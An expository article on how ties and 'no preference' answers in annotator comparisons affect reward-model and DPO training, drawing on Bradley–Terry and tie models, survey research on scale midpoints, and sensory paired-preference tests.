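# Handling Ties and "No Preference" Answers in Preference Data for Reward Models

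## Ties and how preference data trains a model

Preference data record which of two texts a person judged better. Developers of large language models collect them by showing an annotator a prompt with two responses and asking which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, and then use the scores to guide further training of the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A tie is a recorded judgment that neither response is better. Ties are frequent where people can give them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30–40% of votes were draws in three collections of public votes between anonymous chatbots. The usual method of training a reward model does not include a tie as a possible outcome.

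In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, one user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The response "What kind of running are you interested in?" is labeled "chosen", and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" is labeled "rejected". *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives this pair as an example that could pass for a tie. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two responses an average score difference of 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. These scores are evidence about the models, and the annotator may still have had a reason for the choice. If the annotator saw no difference, the pair could still be recorded with a winner, marked as a tie, or left out of the data. The effect of each option on the model depends on how training uses the record.

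### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons became the standard training data for practical reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice.

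The most common of these is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Reward models work with scores that can take any value, positive or negative, so the usual form writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing through by e^(r_A) then gives

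P(A beats B) = σ(d), with d = r_A − r_B and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the reward difference d, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. Each response wins half the time when d = 0, and A wins about 73% of the time when d = 1.

To build the reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. The network scores the chosen and the rejected response, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one pair, that means lowering the loss

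−log σ(d), where d is now the chosen score minus the rejected score.

The table gives the arithmetic for a pair in which the annotator chose A. The last column is the slope of the loss, 1 − σ(d), which measures how strongly the pair pushes the two scores further apart.

| d | A wins | B wins | Loss | Push on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
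| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a language model that earns high reward without drifting far from a reference model (normally its own starting point). Rearranging the exact solution to this problem gives the reward r as β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the penalty for drift. The prompt term cancels in the reward difference d, so the same loss −log σ(d) can train the language model directly. Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when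 the current scores rank the pair wrongly. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so d is 0 for every pair, and a confident label carries the same weight as a guess.

### Why a tie has no place in this loss

In every row of the table, the two winning probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a tie. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this. Each response has one fixed utility, but an annotator perceives it with some personal bias and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick A is exactly σ(d). Two perceived utilities drawn from a continuous distribution are equal with probability zero, so the model doesn't produce ties.

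Forcing annotators to choose does not solve the problem. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so it has no minimum at d = 0. If the annotator of the running question picked a response at random, training starts with d near zero and increases it, with a gradient of magnitude 0.50, just as it would if the rejected response had been nonsensical and dangerous.

With enough annotators the damage would cancel out. If half of a large group picked each response, the combined loss would be lowest at d = 0, the correct value for a tie. Reward modeling rarely has that many judgments. Sun and colleagues contrast it with chatbot ranking, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, while each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. The network does generalize across similar pairs, so annotators' choices on many similar prompts can still average out if they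 are truly random. But an annotator who breaks ties by taking the longer response, or the one on the left, adds a regular pattern that the reward model can learn.

Christiano and colleagues let their contractors declare two clips equally good instead of forcing a choice. The label then put half its weight on each clip, which makes the loss −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d). This loss is lowest when d = 0. This is a reasonable workaround, but the underlying model still has only two outcomes, so it cannot predict how often people will tie. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models extend Bradley–Terry by adding a tie as a third outcome. Using the half-and-half label also assumes that the annotator meant the clips were equally good.

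### What a tie can mean

Sometimes a tie means that two answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses the request "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally valid answers. A good reward model should score all the correct colors close together and well above any wrong answer. A large gap between the scores for "red" and "green" would be arbitrary, and a language model trained on those scores would give less varied answers without becoming more accurate. Tang and colleagues found draws more often on very easy and highly objective questions, which fits this reading.

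In other cases a difference exists but is too small for the annotator to notice reliably, or at all. The two running questions are probably of this kind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, shows how inconsistent such judgments can be. Its participants compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers considered the "slightly better" answers so inconsistent that they tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that whether an annotator reports a slight preference or a tie depends partly on the day they are asked.

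Two responses can also be equally useless. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators could choose "Tie" for two equally good responses and "Both bad / cannot judge" for two that were wrong or malformed, or for an item they could not judge reliably. The loss treats two excellent responses and two terrible ones the same way, with a target of d = 0. The difference may matter a great deal to a developer, because a prompt with two bad responses needs better responses, not a finer comparison. However, the second label combines pairs that annotators were confident were bad with items they could not judge.

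Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". In one task, the contractors judged how well a simulated robot kept a pendulum upright. When the pendulum had fallen in both clips, the answer was "tie". When it had swung off the side of the screen, the instructions told them to expect many "can't tells", and those pairs were left out of the training data. Someone who does not read code also has no basis for comparing two programs, and some material gives nobody much to prefer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) mention generic greetings, which annotators must still rate. They connect such answers with what survey researchers call non-attitudes, opinions that people produce on request without holding them.

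Annotators may choose a tie just because it is the quickest way to the next item. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is just good enough to complete the task. Contractors in the 2017 experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, at an average of three to five seconds per pair, so it is easy to imagine that they were tempted to do this. Removing the tie button would not solve the problem, because a tired annotator can click "A" just as fast, and the careless answers would then be mixed in with real preferences and harder to find.

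Finally, an annotator may see clearly what is good about each response and still find neither better, because their strengths differ. For example, one may be accurate but curt, and the other kind but a little vague. If the two were exactly equal, slightly improving the vague response would make it the better one, but here it might not. This relation is called incomparability, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that practical methods deal with it by discarding the samples.

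Developers cannot tell from a click on "tie" which of these led to it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, for instance by asking the same question twice or in different words. In two datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is for harm ratings, not ties, and such a filter could also remove people whose views are complicated rather than absent. They also accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably do rest on stable preferences. Variation is not always a defect, either. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. In the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to d ≈ 1.1.

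### Ties from one annotator and ties from several

Many datasets combine several people's judgments of each pair, which can produce a tie even when no annotator chose one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators gave the direction and strength of their preference as a signed number. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 mean that two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. The average is about −0.33, and the paper excluded such pairs from reward-model training on the ground that an average near zero signals low confidence.

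Three votes of 0 would lead to the same exclusion, but in that case the annotators agree that the responses are equally good. With votes of −1, −1 and 1, every annotator has a preference and the preferences conflict, whether because of random error or because the annotators want different things from a response. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these split votes as three separate wins would not return a tie, because a two-to-one majority gives d = log 2, or about 0.69.

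The difference between indifference and disagreement is easy to miss because the usual theory starts from the pooled preference rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes comparison labels as samples from the preferences of a population in which each annotator may have a private reward function. A population rate of 50% can come from people who are all indifferent or from two equal groups with strong, opposite views. Bradley–Terry represents both cases by d = 0, and because it assumes one fixed utility per response, it has to treat the disagreement between the two groups as noise around a shared opinion.

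### The decisions in order

A developer first has to choose the answer options, and this choice limits all the later ones. Lambert shows a five-point scale with "Tie" at its center and an eight-point scale, used in some early work on RLHF, which has no center and so rules out ties. In that early work, the developers reduced the eight points to a winner and a loser before training. Liu and colleagues show that if annotators break ties at random and a Bradley–Terry model treats the results as ordinary preferences, the model underestimates the reward differences. They propose a correction, but it requires a value for how readily annotators call a tie, which forced answers do not provide.

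If the data do include ties, the developer must decide how to count them. The simplest option is to drop them. The developer can also count each tie as half a win for each response or pick a winner at random. The next choice is which model to fit, either plain Bradley–Terry or a version with a tie outcome, and with it the loss that determines how tied pairs affect the scores. If several people judged each pair, the developer must also decide whether to average their answers, take the majority or keep the individual votes, preferably before discarding any votes.

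The last decision is how to test the trained model. Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Ties have no chosen response, so developers tend to leave them out of the test. A reward model could then score "red" far above "green", even though the two are tied, without lowering its accuracy.

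## Neutral points on rating scales

In some projects, annotators rate each response on its own, for instance from 1 to 5, and the developer then converts the ratings into preference pairs. Whoever designs the scale must decide whether to include a midpoint and what to call it. Survey researchers have run experiments on this since the 1940s. Most of their questions concern public issues, so the percentages may not apply to people who grade text, but midpoints probably cause the same kinds of problems.

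The meaning of a midpoint depends on whether the scale is bipolar or unipolar. A bipolar scale runs from one pole to its opposite, such as "very bad" to "very good". A unipolar scale runs from none of a quality to a lot of it, such as "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, note that a unipolar midpoint usually expresses a moderate level, while a bipolar one can express indifference or ambivalence. An annotator who has no idea how good a response is could pick "neither good nor bad", whereas picking "moderately helpful" makes a claim about the response.

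### How a midpoint changes the answers

Researchers usually test the effect of offering a middle option with a split-ballot experiment, in which each random half of a sample gets a different version of the same question. For example, in the 1970s and 1980s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether marijuana laws should be stricter or less strict. One half also heard the option of keeping the laws as they were. In the other half, interviewers recorded that answer only if the respondent volunteered it.

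Far more people give a neutral answer when the question offers one. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that offering a neutral option raised the neutral share by 10 to 20 percentage points in Presser and Schuman's experiments and by 15 to 49 points in a British series. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) ran the British series of six split-ballot tests, described in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, and found few significant differences between social groups in the size of the effect.

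For most purposes, it matters more whether the balance of the other answers changes. Suppose 48% are in favor, 32% are against and 20% volunteer a middle answer. If an explicit midpoint raises the middle to 40% and draws proportionally from both sides, 36% are in favor and 24% against, and the ratio is still three to two. Presser and Schuman found this pattern in their own studies and in earlier ones. But the balance changed in two of Kalton and colleagues' three experiments with three-point scales, so a designer can't assume that a midpoint only removes the undecided.

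These experiments also don't show which version is better. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) point out in *Middle Alternatives Revisited* that two explanations fit the shift equally well. Neutral people may have had to take a side when there was no midpoint, or people with a leaning may have been satisficing, choosing the midpoint to avoid the effort of working out which way they leaned.

One way to separate the two is to ask people who choose the midpoint whether they lean to one side, as Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) did in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*. If these people had been hiding a preference, moving them to the side they named should have made the answers better predictors of related attitudes and behavior. It did not, and the researchers concluded that people at the midpoint belonged there. Sturgis and colleagues object that this result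 is evidence only against satisficing, because asking people with no opinion which way they lean would not improve prediction either.

### What people mean by "neither"

Sturgis and colleagues therefore asked people directly. Interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 3,113 people across Britain in spring 2008. Each person answered one of three questions, assigned at random, on a five-point scale with a "neither/nor" midpoint. Anyone who chose the midpoint then had to say whether they had no opinion, had an opinion "right in the middle", or meant something else. People in the last group explained in their own words what they meant, and coders sorted their answers.

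| Question | Chose the midpoint | Of these: no opinion | Of these: neutral | Of these: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Importance of nanotechnology for Britain | 12% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Benefits of genetically modified food outweigh dangers | 27% | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Fewer than 6% of all respondents held a neutral opinion of the European Commission, although 30% had chosen the neutral answer. When the researchers reclassified the neutral answers that concealed a "don't know", men no longer appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women, but part of that change comes from the smaller sample.

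Of those who chose the midpoint of the Commission question when they meant "don't know", 46% were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly said they didn't know, so laziness does not explain the pattern well. Sturgis and colleagues think that interested people feel they ought to have an opinion and choose "neither" to save face. Paid annotators may feel something similar, since admitting that they cannot judge a response could make them look unfit for the job. This is a guess, though, because nobody in this experiment was at risk of losing work.

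The numbers are probably close to a worst case. The researchers deliberately chose obscure issues so that they would have enough people without opinions to study, and they expect fewer concealed "don't knows" on familiar ones. The follow-up question may also have inflated the count by listing "I don't really have an opinion" first and making it an easy way to avoid the question. Still, an annotator who must rate a proof or a legal memo outside their field is in much the same position as a member of the public asked about nanotechnology.

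### Whether a "don't know" option helps

Sturgis and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, putting "don't know" on the scale, in October 2008 with a fresh sample of 2,084 people. Half of them saw the option on the answer card. On the Commission question, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31% with the option, but the midpoint share hardly moved, from 25% to 24%. The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On genetically modified food, the option made almost no difference to the answers. After the follow-up question, the truly neutral share was about the same with and without the option, at 5% to 6% for the Commission and 8% for the food question.

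Losing those satisfied and dissatisfied answers is a gain if they didn't reflect real opinions, and some were surely guesses. Kalton and Schuman describe two questions about proposed laws that few respondents could have heard of, yet 30% gave an opinion. An explicit "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. A stronger filter, which asks beforehand whether the person has an opinion, typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. With the "don't knows" excluded, opinions usually split about the same way as before.

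But some people who choose a "no opinion" option do have an opinion. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analyzed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were the most attracted to these options. Satisficing would produce this pattern if forming an opinion takes them more effort, but the pattern doesn't prove satisficing, because less educated people may also know less about the issues. For a reward model, the danger is that the dataset loses some annotators' judgments more often than others'.

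### How measurement models treat the midpoint

Many ratings from one annotator can help show how that person uses the midpoint of the scale. Psychometricians model this in two main ways.

In the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, the midpoint is one step on an ordered scale like any other. In a survey, the underlying quantity is a person's attitude. For ratings of AI responses it can be the quality q of a response, with a set of thresholds b₂ < b₃ < b₄ < b₅ for each annotator. The chance of a rating of at least k is

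P(rating ≥ k) = σ(a(q − b_k)),

where σ is again the logistic function and a sets how sharply the annotator distinguishes levels of quality. The chance of a 3 is the chance of at least 3 minus the chance of at least 4.

When a = 2, an annotator with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives a fairly good response (q = 1) a 3 in 22% of cases and a 4 in 46%. An annotator more reluctant to leave the midpoint might have thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and would give the same response a 3 in 72% of cases. Overuse of the midpoint therefore shows up as a wide gap between b₃ and b₄. To estimate the gap, the analyst needs several annotators to rate the same responses, because someone who received a batch of mediocre responses would also give many 3s.

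The graded response model only works if a 3 lies between a 2 and a 4. Martinsson (2019), in *Scale mid points*, notes that people sometimes choose the middle because they lack knowledge or interest, and that midpoint answers given for any reason other than a neutral or intermediate attitude violate the assumption of an ordered scale. An analyst can check this assumption because, under the model, 3s should be most common for middling responses and rarer toward both ends. If an annotator gives 3s just as often to responses that everyone else considers excellent or terrible, they are probably using 3 to skip items.

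Response-tree models drop the assumption that the midpoint lies on the same scale. They split a five-point rating into a sequence of decisions. The annotator either takes the midpoint or takes a side. An annotator who takes a side goes up or down, and then chooses the mild or the extreme answer. If M is the chance of taking the midpoint, U the chance of going up and E the chance of going to the extreme, then

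P(3) = M, P(4) = (1 − M) · U · (1 − E), P(5) = (1 − M) · U · E,

and the formulas for 2 and 1 have 1 − U in place of U. The table shows two annotators who lean upward equally often (U = 0.75, E = 0.2) but differ in M.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0.2 | 4% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 12% |
| M = 0.6 | 2% | 8% | 60% | 24% | 6% |

Both annotators rate upward three times as often as downward, but their average raw ratings, 3.48 and 3.24, hide this. In a tree model, the analyst estimates each annotator's tendency to choose the midpoint separately from direction. A high tendency across unrelated prompts indicates a habit. The tree also fits Presser and Schuman's finding that the midpoint draws evenly from both sides, as happens when the choice to take it is unrelated to direction. Kalton and colleagues found exceptions, which suggest that the two can be linked.

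The simple form of the tree excludes 3s from the estimate of direction, so it discards a valid measurement if annotators use 3 to mean "average". Neither model explains why an annotator prefers the middle, and both need many ratings per person. A follow-up question like the one Sturgis and colleagues used can give the reason for a single answer.

### How ratings become ties

To train a reward model on pairs, a developer can take two rated responses to the same prompt and label the higher-rated one the winner. Two responses both rated 4 then form a tie, although nobody compared them. The annotator might have immediately preferred one if they had seen them side by side.

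The number of tied ratings depends on how many points the scale has. Suppose an annotator would rate four responses 8, 7, 6 and 3 on a ten-point scale. Merging neighboring points two at a time gives a five-point scale, on which the ratings become 4, 4, 3 and 2, and one pair of responses ties. Merging them five at a time gives a two-point scale, on which the ratings become 2, 2, 2 and 1, and three pairs tie.

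| Response | Ten points | Five points | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | good |
| B | 7 | 4 | good |
| C | 6 | 3 | good |
| D | 3 | 2 | bad |
| Tied pairs, out of six | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The responses are the same in every column. On the two-point scale, half the pairs become ties, and the developer loses the information that A was better than C.

More generally, if two responses get their ratings independently from the same distribution, the chance of a tie is the sum of the squared shares of the categories. With five equally popular categories, that chance is 20%. For the annotators in the tree example, it is 31% when M = 0.2 and 43% when M = 0.6, so annotators who habitually choose the middle produce ties between responses that may differ a good deal. Removing the midpoint does not remove ties, because two responses can still both get a 3. With four equally popular categories, the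 chance of a tie rises to 25%.

A finer scale has the opposite problem of producing a winner where a tie would be more accurate, as when an annotator rates A an 8 and B a 7 but would have reversed the ratings on another day. Comparing ratings from different people adds more error, because a 4 from a strict annotator may indicate a better response than a 5 from a generous one. Concealed "don't know" answers are worse still. If an annotator who can't judge a response gives it a 3, it beats every response rated 2 and loses to every response rated 4, and the reward model is trained on these results as if they were real preferences.

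### Choosing a scale for single responses

Most of the evidence on data quality favors a midpoint. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) used an experiment in the 1992 Euro-Barometer, a European public opinion survey, with agree–disagree statements about science and technology. Offering a midpoint reduced random error in the answers and did not change their validity, the degree to which they measure the intended attitude. If the midpoint had mainly attracted people who wanted to avoid thinking, validity should have fallen.

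Wang and Krosnick (2020) reached a similar result with four types of question in six telephone surveys. Omitting the midpoint lowered data quality when that midpoint was "fair" or "about equally", and it never helped for unipolar questions. When the midpoint was "neither good nor bad", a follow-up question about which way people leaned improved quality slightly, but the effect was only marginally statistically significant.

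Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping the midpoint because a minority of people are truly neutral, but they take seriously the objection that it can conceal other answers, and they doubt that "neither/nor" is the right label. For AI responses, a unipolar scale with a concrete middle such as "moderately helpful" avoids much of the ambiguity. A separate "cannot judge" button is still worth having because it keeps at least some unusable ratings out of the pairs. The British results suggest that it will miss some, so a developer could ask a random sample of annotators who chose the middle what they meant.

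Researchers agree less on the number of points. Malhotra and colleagues found that bipolar scales with seven points measured attitudes more accurately than scales with three, five or nine. Sturgis and colleagues cite work by Duane Alwin in which seven-point scales were the least reliable and five-point scales did about as well as four-point ones. The two results concern different measures of quality, and neither comes from ratings of text. More points reduce accidental ties, but only if annotators can use them consistently. A developer can test this in a pilot by having the same people rate some responses twice on each candidate scale. If the winner of a pair changes between rounds about as often as it stays the same, the extra points have only replaced ties with noise.

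## Offering "no preference" in paired comparisons

An annotator who compares two responses side by side can report a tie only if the form offers that option. Food and drink companies also have to decide whether to offer a "no preference" option when they ask consumers which of two products they prefer. The 2025 edition of *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, from the international standards body ASTM, allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" answer. The 2012 edition specified that a forced choice means picking a sample, even at random, and that answers collected with a "no preference" option need different handling. The Australian Wine Research Institute's *Paired Preference* requires tasters to choose one of the two wines.

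### Preferences between identical samples

Some of the best evidence on how people use the "no preference" option comes from placebo trials, in which the tester serves two samples of the same product without saying so. Any preference people report therefore can't reflect a difference between the samples. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such trials with more than 2,000 consumers. When the response sheet for two identical potato chips had a single "no preference" option, about 30% chose it and about 70% reported a preference. The option's position on the sheet made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did.

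Other products gave similar results. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) reports that most consumers stated a preference between identical samples of chips, orange juices and cookies. Deriving preferences from ratings instead gave slightly fewer false preferences. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attributed to its small number of categories, because two samples can more easily get the same rating when there are fewer to choose from.

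They attribute the false preferences to demand characteristics, which are cues in a test that suggest what answer the tester expects. Someone asked which of two samples is better may reasonably assume that the samples differ. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, call this tendency to state a preference "preference bias".

If the setting causes the problem, changing the setting should reduce it. Testers sometimes screen consumers with an identical pair, keeping only those who correctly report no preference. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera‐Quintero et al., 2014) reports that this usually keeps only 20–35% of them, but that different instructions and questions raised the figure to 80–90%. This doesn't prove that the new wording is more accurate overall, because instructions that encourage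 "no preference" for identical samples could also encourage it for samples that differ.

The number of neutral options also affects how often people choose one. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one, the neutral share rose to as much as 60%. The chips were identical, so all of these answers were correct. With pairs that differ, some of the extra neutral answers might come from people who do have a preference.

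These percentages may not apply to text. A taster has to remember the first chip while eating the second, whereas an annotator can reread both responses. But annotators also know that someone is paying them to find differences, so a similar bias is likely.

Placebo trials also give the tester a baseline. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, discuss the "identicality norm", the share of stated preferences to expect for identical samples in a product category. Suppose 200 people compare two identical samples; 70 prefer the first, 70 prefer the second and 60 have no preference. Another 200 people compare products A and B; 90 prefer A, 90 prefer B and 20 have no preference. The products tie, but the fall in neutral answers is far too large to attribute to chance (χ² = 25 with two degrees of freedom). Evidently, many people do prefer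 one product to the other, but they are evenly split. Christensen and colleagues found that an earlier test for such comparisons gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample, and they identified two χ² tests that work well with ordinary sample sizes.

### Is a choice forced after a tie a coin flip?

Several methods for handling ties assume that an annotator who sees no winner but must pick one does so at random. The correction Liu and colleagues propose for forced choices depends on this assumption. If the annotator instead follows a slight preference, the forced answer carries some information.

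A small model shows how much is at stake. Let the annotator's impression of a pair be the reward difference d plus logistic noise, and suppose the annotator calls a tie whenever the impression lies within α of zero. This is the Rao–Kupper model. A leaning annotator who has to break the tie goes by the sign of the impression, so the chance of picking A after a tie is

P(A | tie) = [σ(d) − σ(d − α)] / [σ(d + α) − σ(d − α)].

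An annotator who flips a coin picks A half the time, whatever d is. The table compares the two for α = 1. A is the better response when d is above 0.

| d | Ties | Picks A after a tie: coin flip | Picks A after a tie: leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 22% | 50% | 68% |

Even a leaning annotator is much less accurate when forced to break a tie than when choosing freely. At d = 1, about 81% of the free choices (the answers that aren't ties) favor A, compared with 61% of the forced ones.

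Whether annotators who are forced to choose follow a leaning or flip a coin still matters for the reward model. If they follow a leaning, they pick A with probability σ(d) overall, where d is the reward difference. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this same probability, so forcing a choice does no harm on average. If they flip a coin, A wins only 69% of the time instead of 73% when d = 1, and a plain Bradley–Terry model estimates d at about 0.80. Liu and colleagues' finding that forced choices make the model underestimate reward differences therefore applies only when annotators flip a coin.

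Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, disagree about which account is right. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue for the coin flip. In their model, an observer subtracts the sensation of the first stimulus from that of the second. If the difference is below a lower boundary δ₁, the observer chooses the first stimulus, and if it is above an upper boundary δ₂, the second. Between the boundaries the observer is undecided and, if forced to choose, makes a guess that may be biased toward one position.

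Researchers simulated 2,000 sets of observer characteristics, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each presentation order. Data with an "undecided" answer gave more accurate estimates of what the observers could perceive than forced choices did. This is a good argument for the third option if undecided people guess when forced to choose, but the simulation can't show that they do, because the researchers generated the forced answers by random guessing.

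Forced choices alone can hardly settle the question either. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalyzed published experiments on visual contrast and line length and found that forced data fit almost equally well whether or not the model allowed observers to be undecided. The main evidence against indecision has the same limitation. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared the indecision model with a signal detection model, in which observers always follow even slight evidence, on 19 sets of forced choices that showed a significant decisional bias. The signal detection model did better than the indecision model in 18 sets and better than a simplified version of it in all 19. But the comparison penalized extra parameters, and the indecision model has more of them, so the penalty can decide the result when the two models fit about equally well.

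People's belief that they are guessing is weak evidence that they are. *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* asked undergraduates and online workers how someone might correctly identify, three times in a row, which of two bags was lighter by one grain of sand. Only about 11% of each group thought the person could have felt any difference. Most of the rest said luck, and the others suspected cheating. The study treats the dismissal of a felt difference as a misunderstanding, since a difference too small to notice reliably can still make correct answers slightly more likely than chance. An annotator who says "I'm just guessing" may therefore be choosing slightly better than chance.

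People can perceive a difference without caring about it, though. Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, describe an experiment with fruit drinks that contained 7% or 8% sugar and chips with full or reduced salt. In two of its three test designs, consumers who reported no preference then had to try to tell the samples apart. Lam, King and colleagues (2018) found that, in the final sample of 90 consumers, some of those with no preference succeeded and others failed. Some of the successes were probably luck, but anyone who actually noticed the extra salt and didn't mind it has no faint preference to guide a choice.

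Survey results also suggest that people who give a neutral answer have only weak leanings. Malhotra and colleagues, and Wang and Krosnick, asked follow-up questions to people who chose a midpoint, which improved the data slightly at best.

None of these studies asked people to choose between two texts after calling a tie, so it remains uncertain how informative such forced choices are for AI responses. If two responses differ slightly, a forced choice probably carries some information about which is better, but much less than a free choice. Treating it as random is a reasonable approximation for close pairs, but developers should not give it the same weight as a free choice.

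Choices between items that raters can't tell apart also need not split evenly. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, describes a 1956 experiment by Mitchell with four pairs of whiskeys, ranging from identical to very different. People tended to favor the whiskey they tasted first, and the tendency grew as the pairs became more similar, from not significant for the most different pair to highly significant for the identical one. The direction of the bias varies, however. Hunt also cites a 1972 review of 247 food comparisons, in which the first product had an advantage of at least two percentage points in 24% of the tests and the second had one in 46%.

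For a reward model, position bias is easier to handle than length bias. The model's input doesn't include which side each response was on, so if the developer randomizes the sides, an annotator's preference for one side becomes random noise. Randomizing doesn't correct a habit of picking the longer response.

### How forcing a choice changes the other answers

Forcing a choice can also affect which kind of option people pick. In 2003, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported that people who had to choose picked compromise options, those with middling values on each attribute, more often than people who could decline to choose. An uncertain buyer can easily justify a compromise. A pair of responses has no middle option, but an annotator who can't decide between a cautious answer and an unusual one might pick the cautious one because it is easier to justify.

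*Rejectable Choice Sets* proposes that a no-choice option can alter choices even when nobody selects it. A shopper who may leave with nothing has to consider whether each product is acceptable, as well as which is better. In an annotation task, the no-choice option is closer to a "both bad" button than to a tie button. Adding a "both bad" button could lead annotators to pay more attention to serious errors and less to style, even on pairs where they still choose a winner. A developer could test this with a split-ballot experiment.

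The main argument for leaving out the neutral option comes from personality questionnaires. If job applicants rate themselves on "I work hard" and "I get along with people", many will agree strongly with both. A forced-choice questionnaire makes them choose the statement that describes them better. Test designers often pair equally flattering statements so that applicants can't just pick the more impressive one.

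In 2011, Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published the Thurstonian item response model, which is widely used for such answers. Each statement has a utility that depends on the respondent's traits and a normally distributed error, and the respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. As in the Bradley–Terry model, exact ties have probability zero. Graded versions replace the choice with a scale such as "much more like me", "slightly more like me" and "about the same". The model places several thresholds on the difference between the two utilities, and "about the same" covers the interval around zero.

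The case for forcing a choice is weaker in annotation than in questionnaires. Annotators aren't describing themselves, so they have less reason to praise both responses. A questionnaire also combines many answers from one person to estimate a few traits, so random choices average out better than in most preference datasets.

### Choosing the buttons

The available option sets differ mainly in what a developer can find out afterwards.

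| Options | What the developer learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A winner for every pair | Equal pairs get arbitrary winners |
| A, B, tie | Which pairs have no clear winner | Ties with different causes look the same |
| A, B, tie, both bad | Which prompts need better responses | Annotators may judge acceptability instead of comparing |
| A, B, tie, cannot judge | Which answers to leave out | Annotators may skip hard pairs, or hide that they can't judge |

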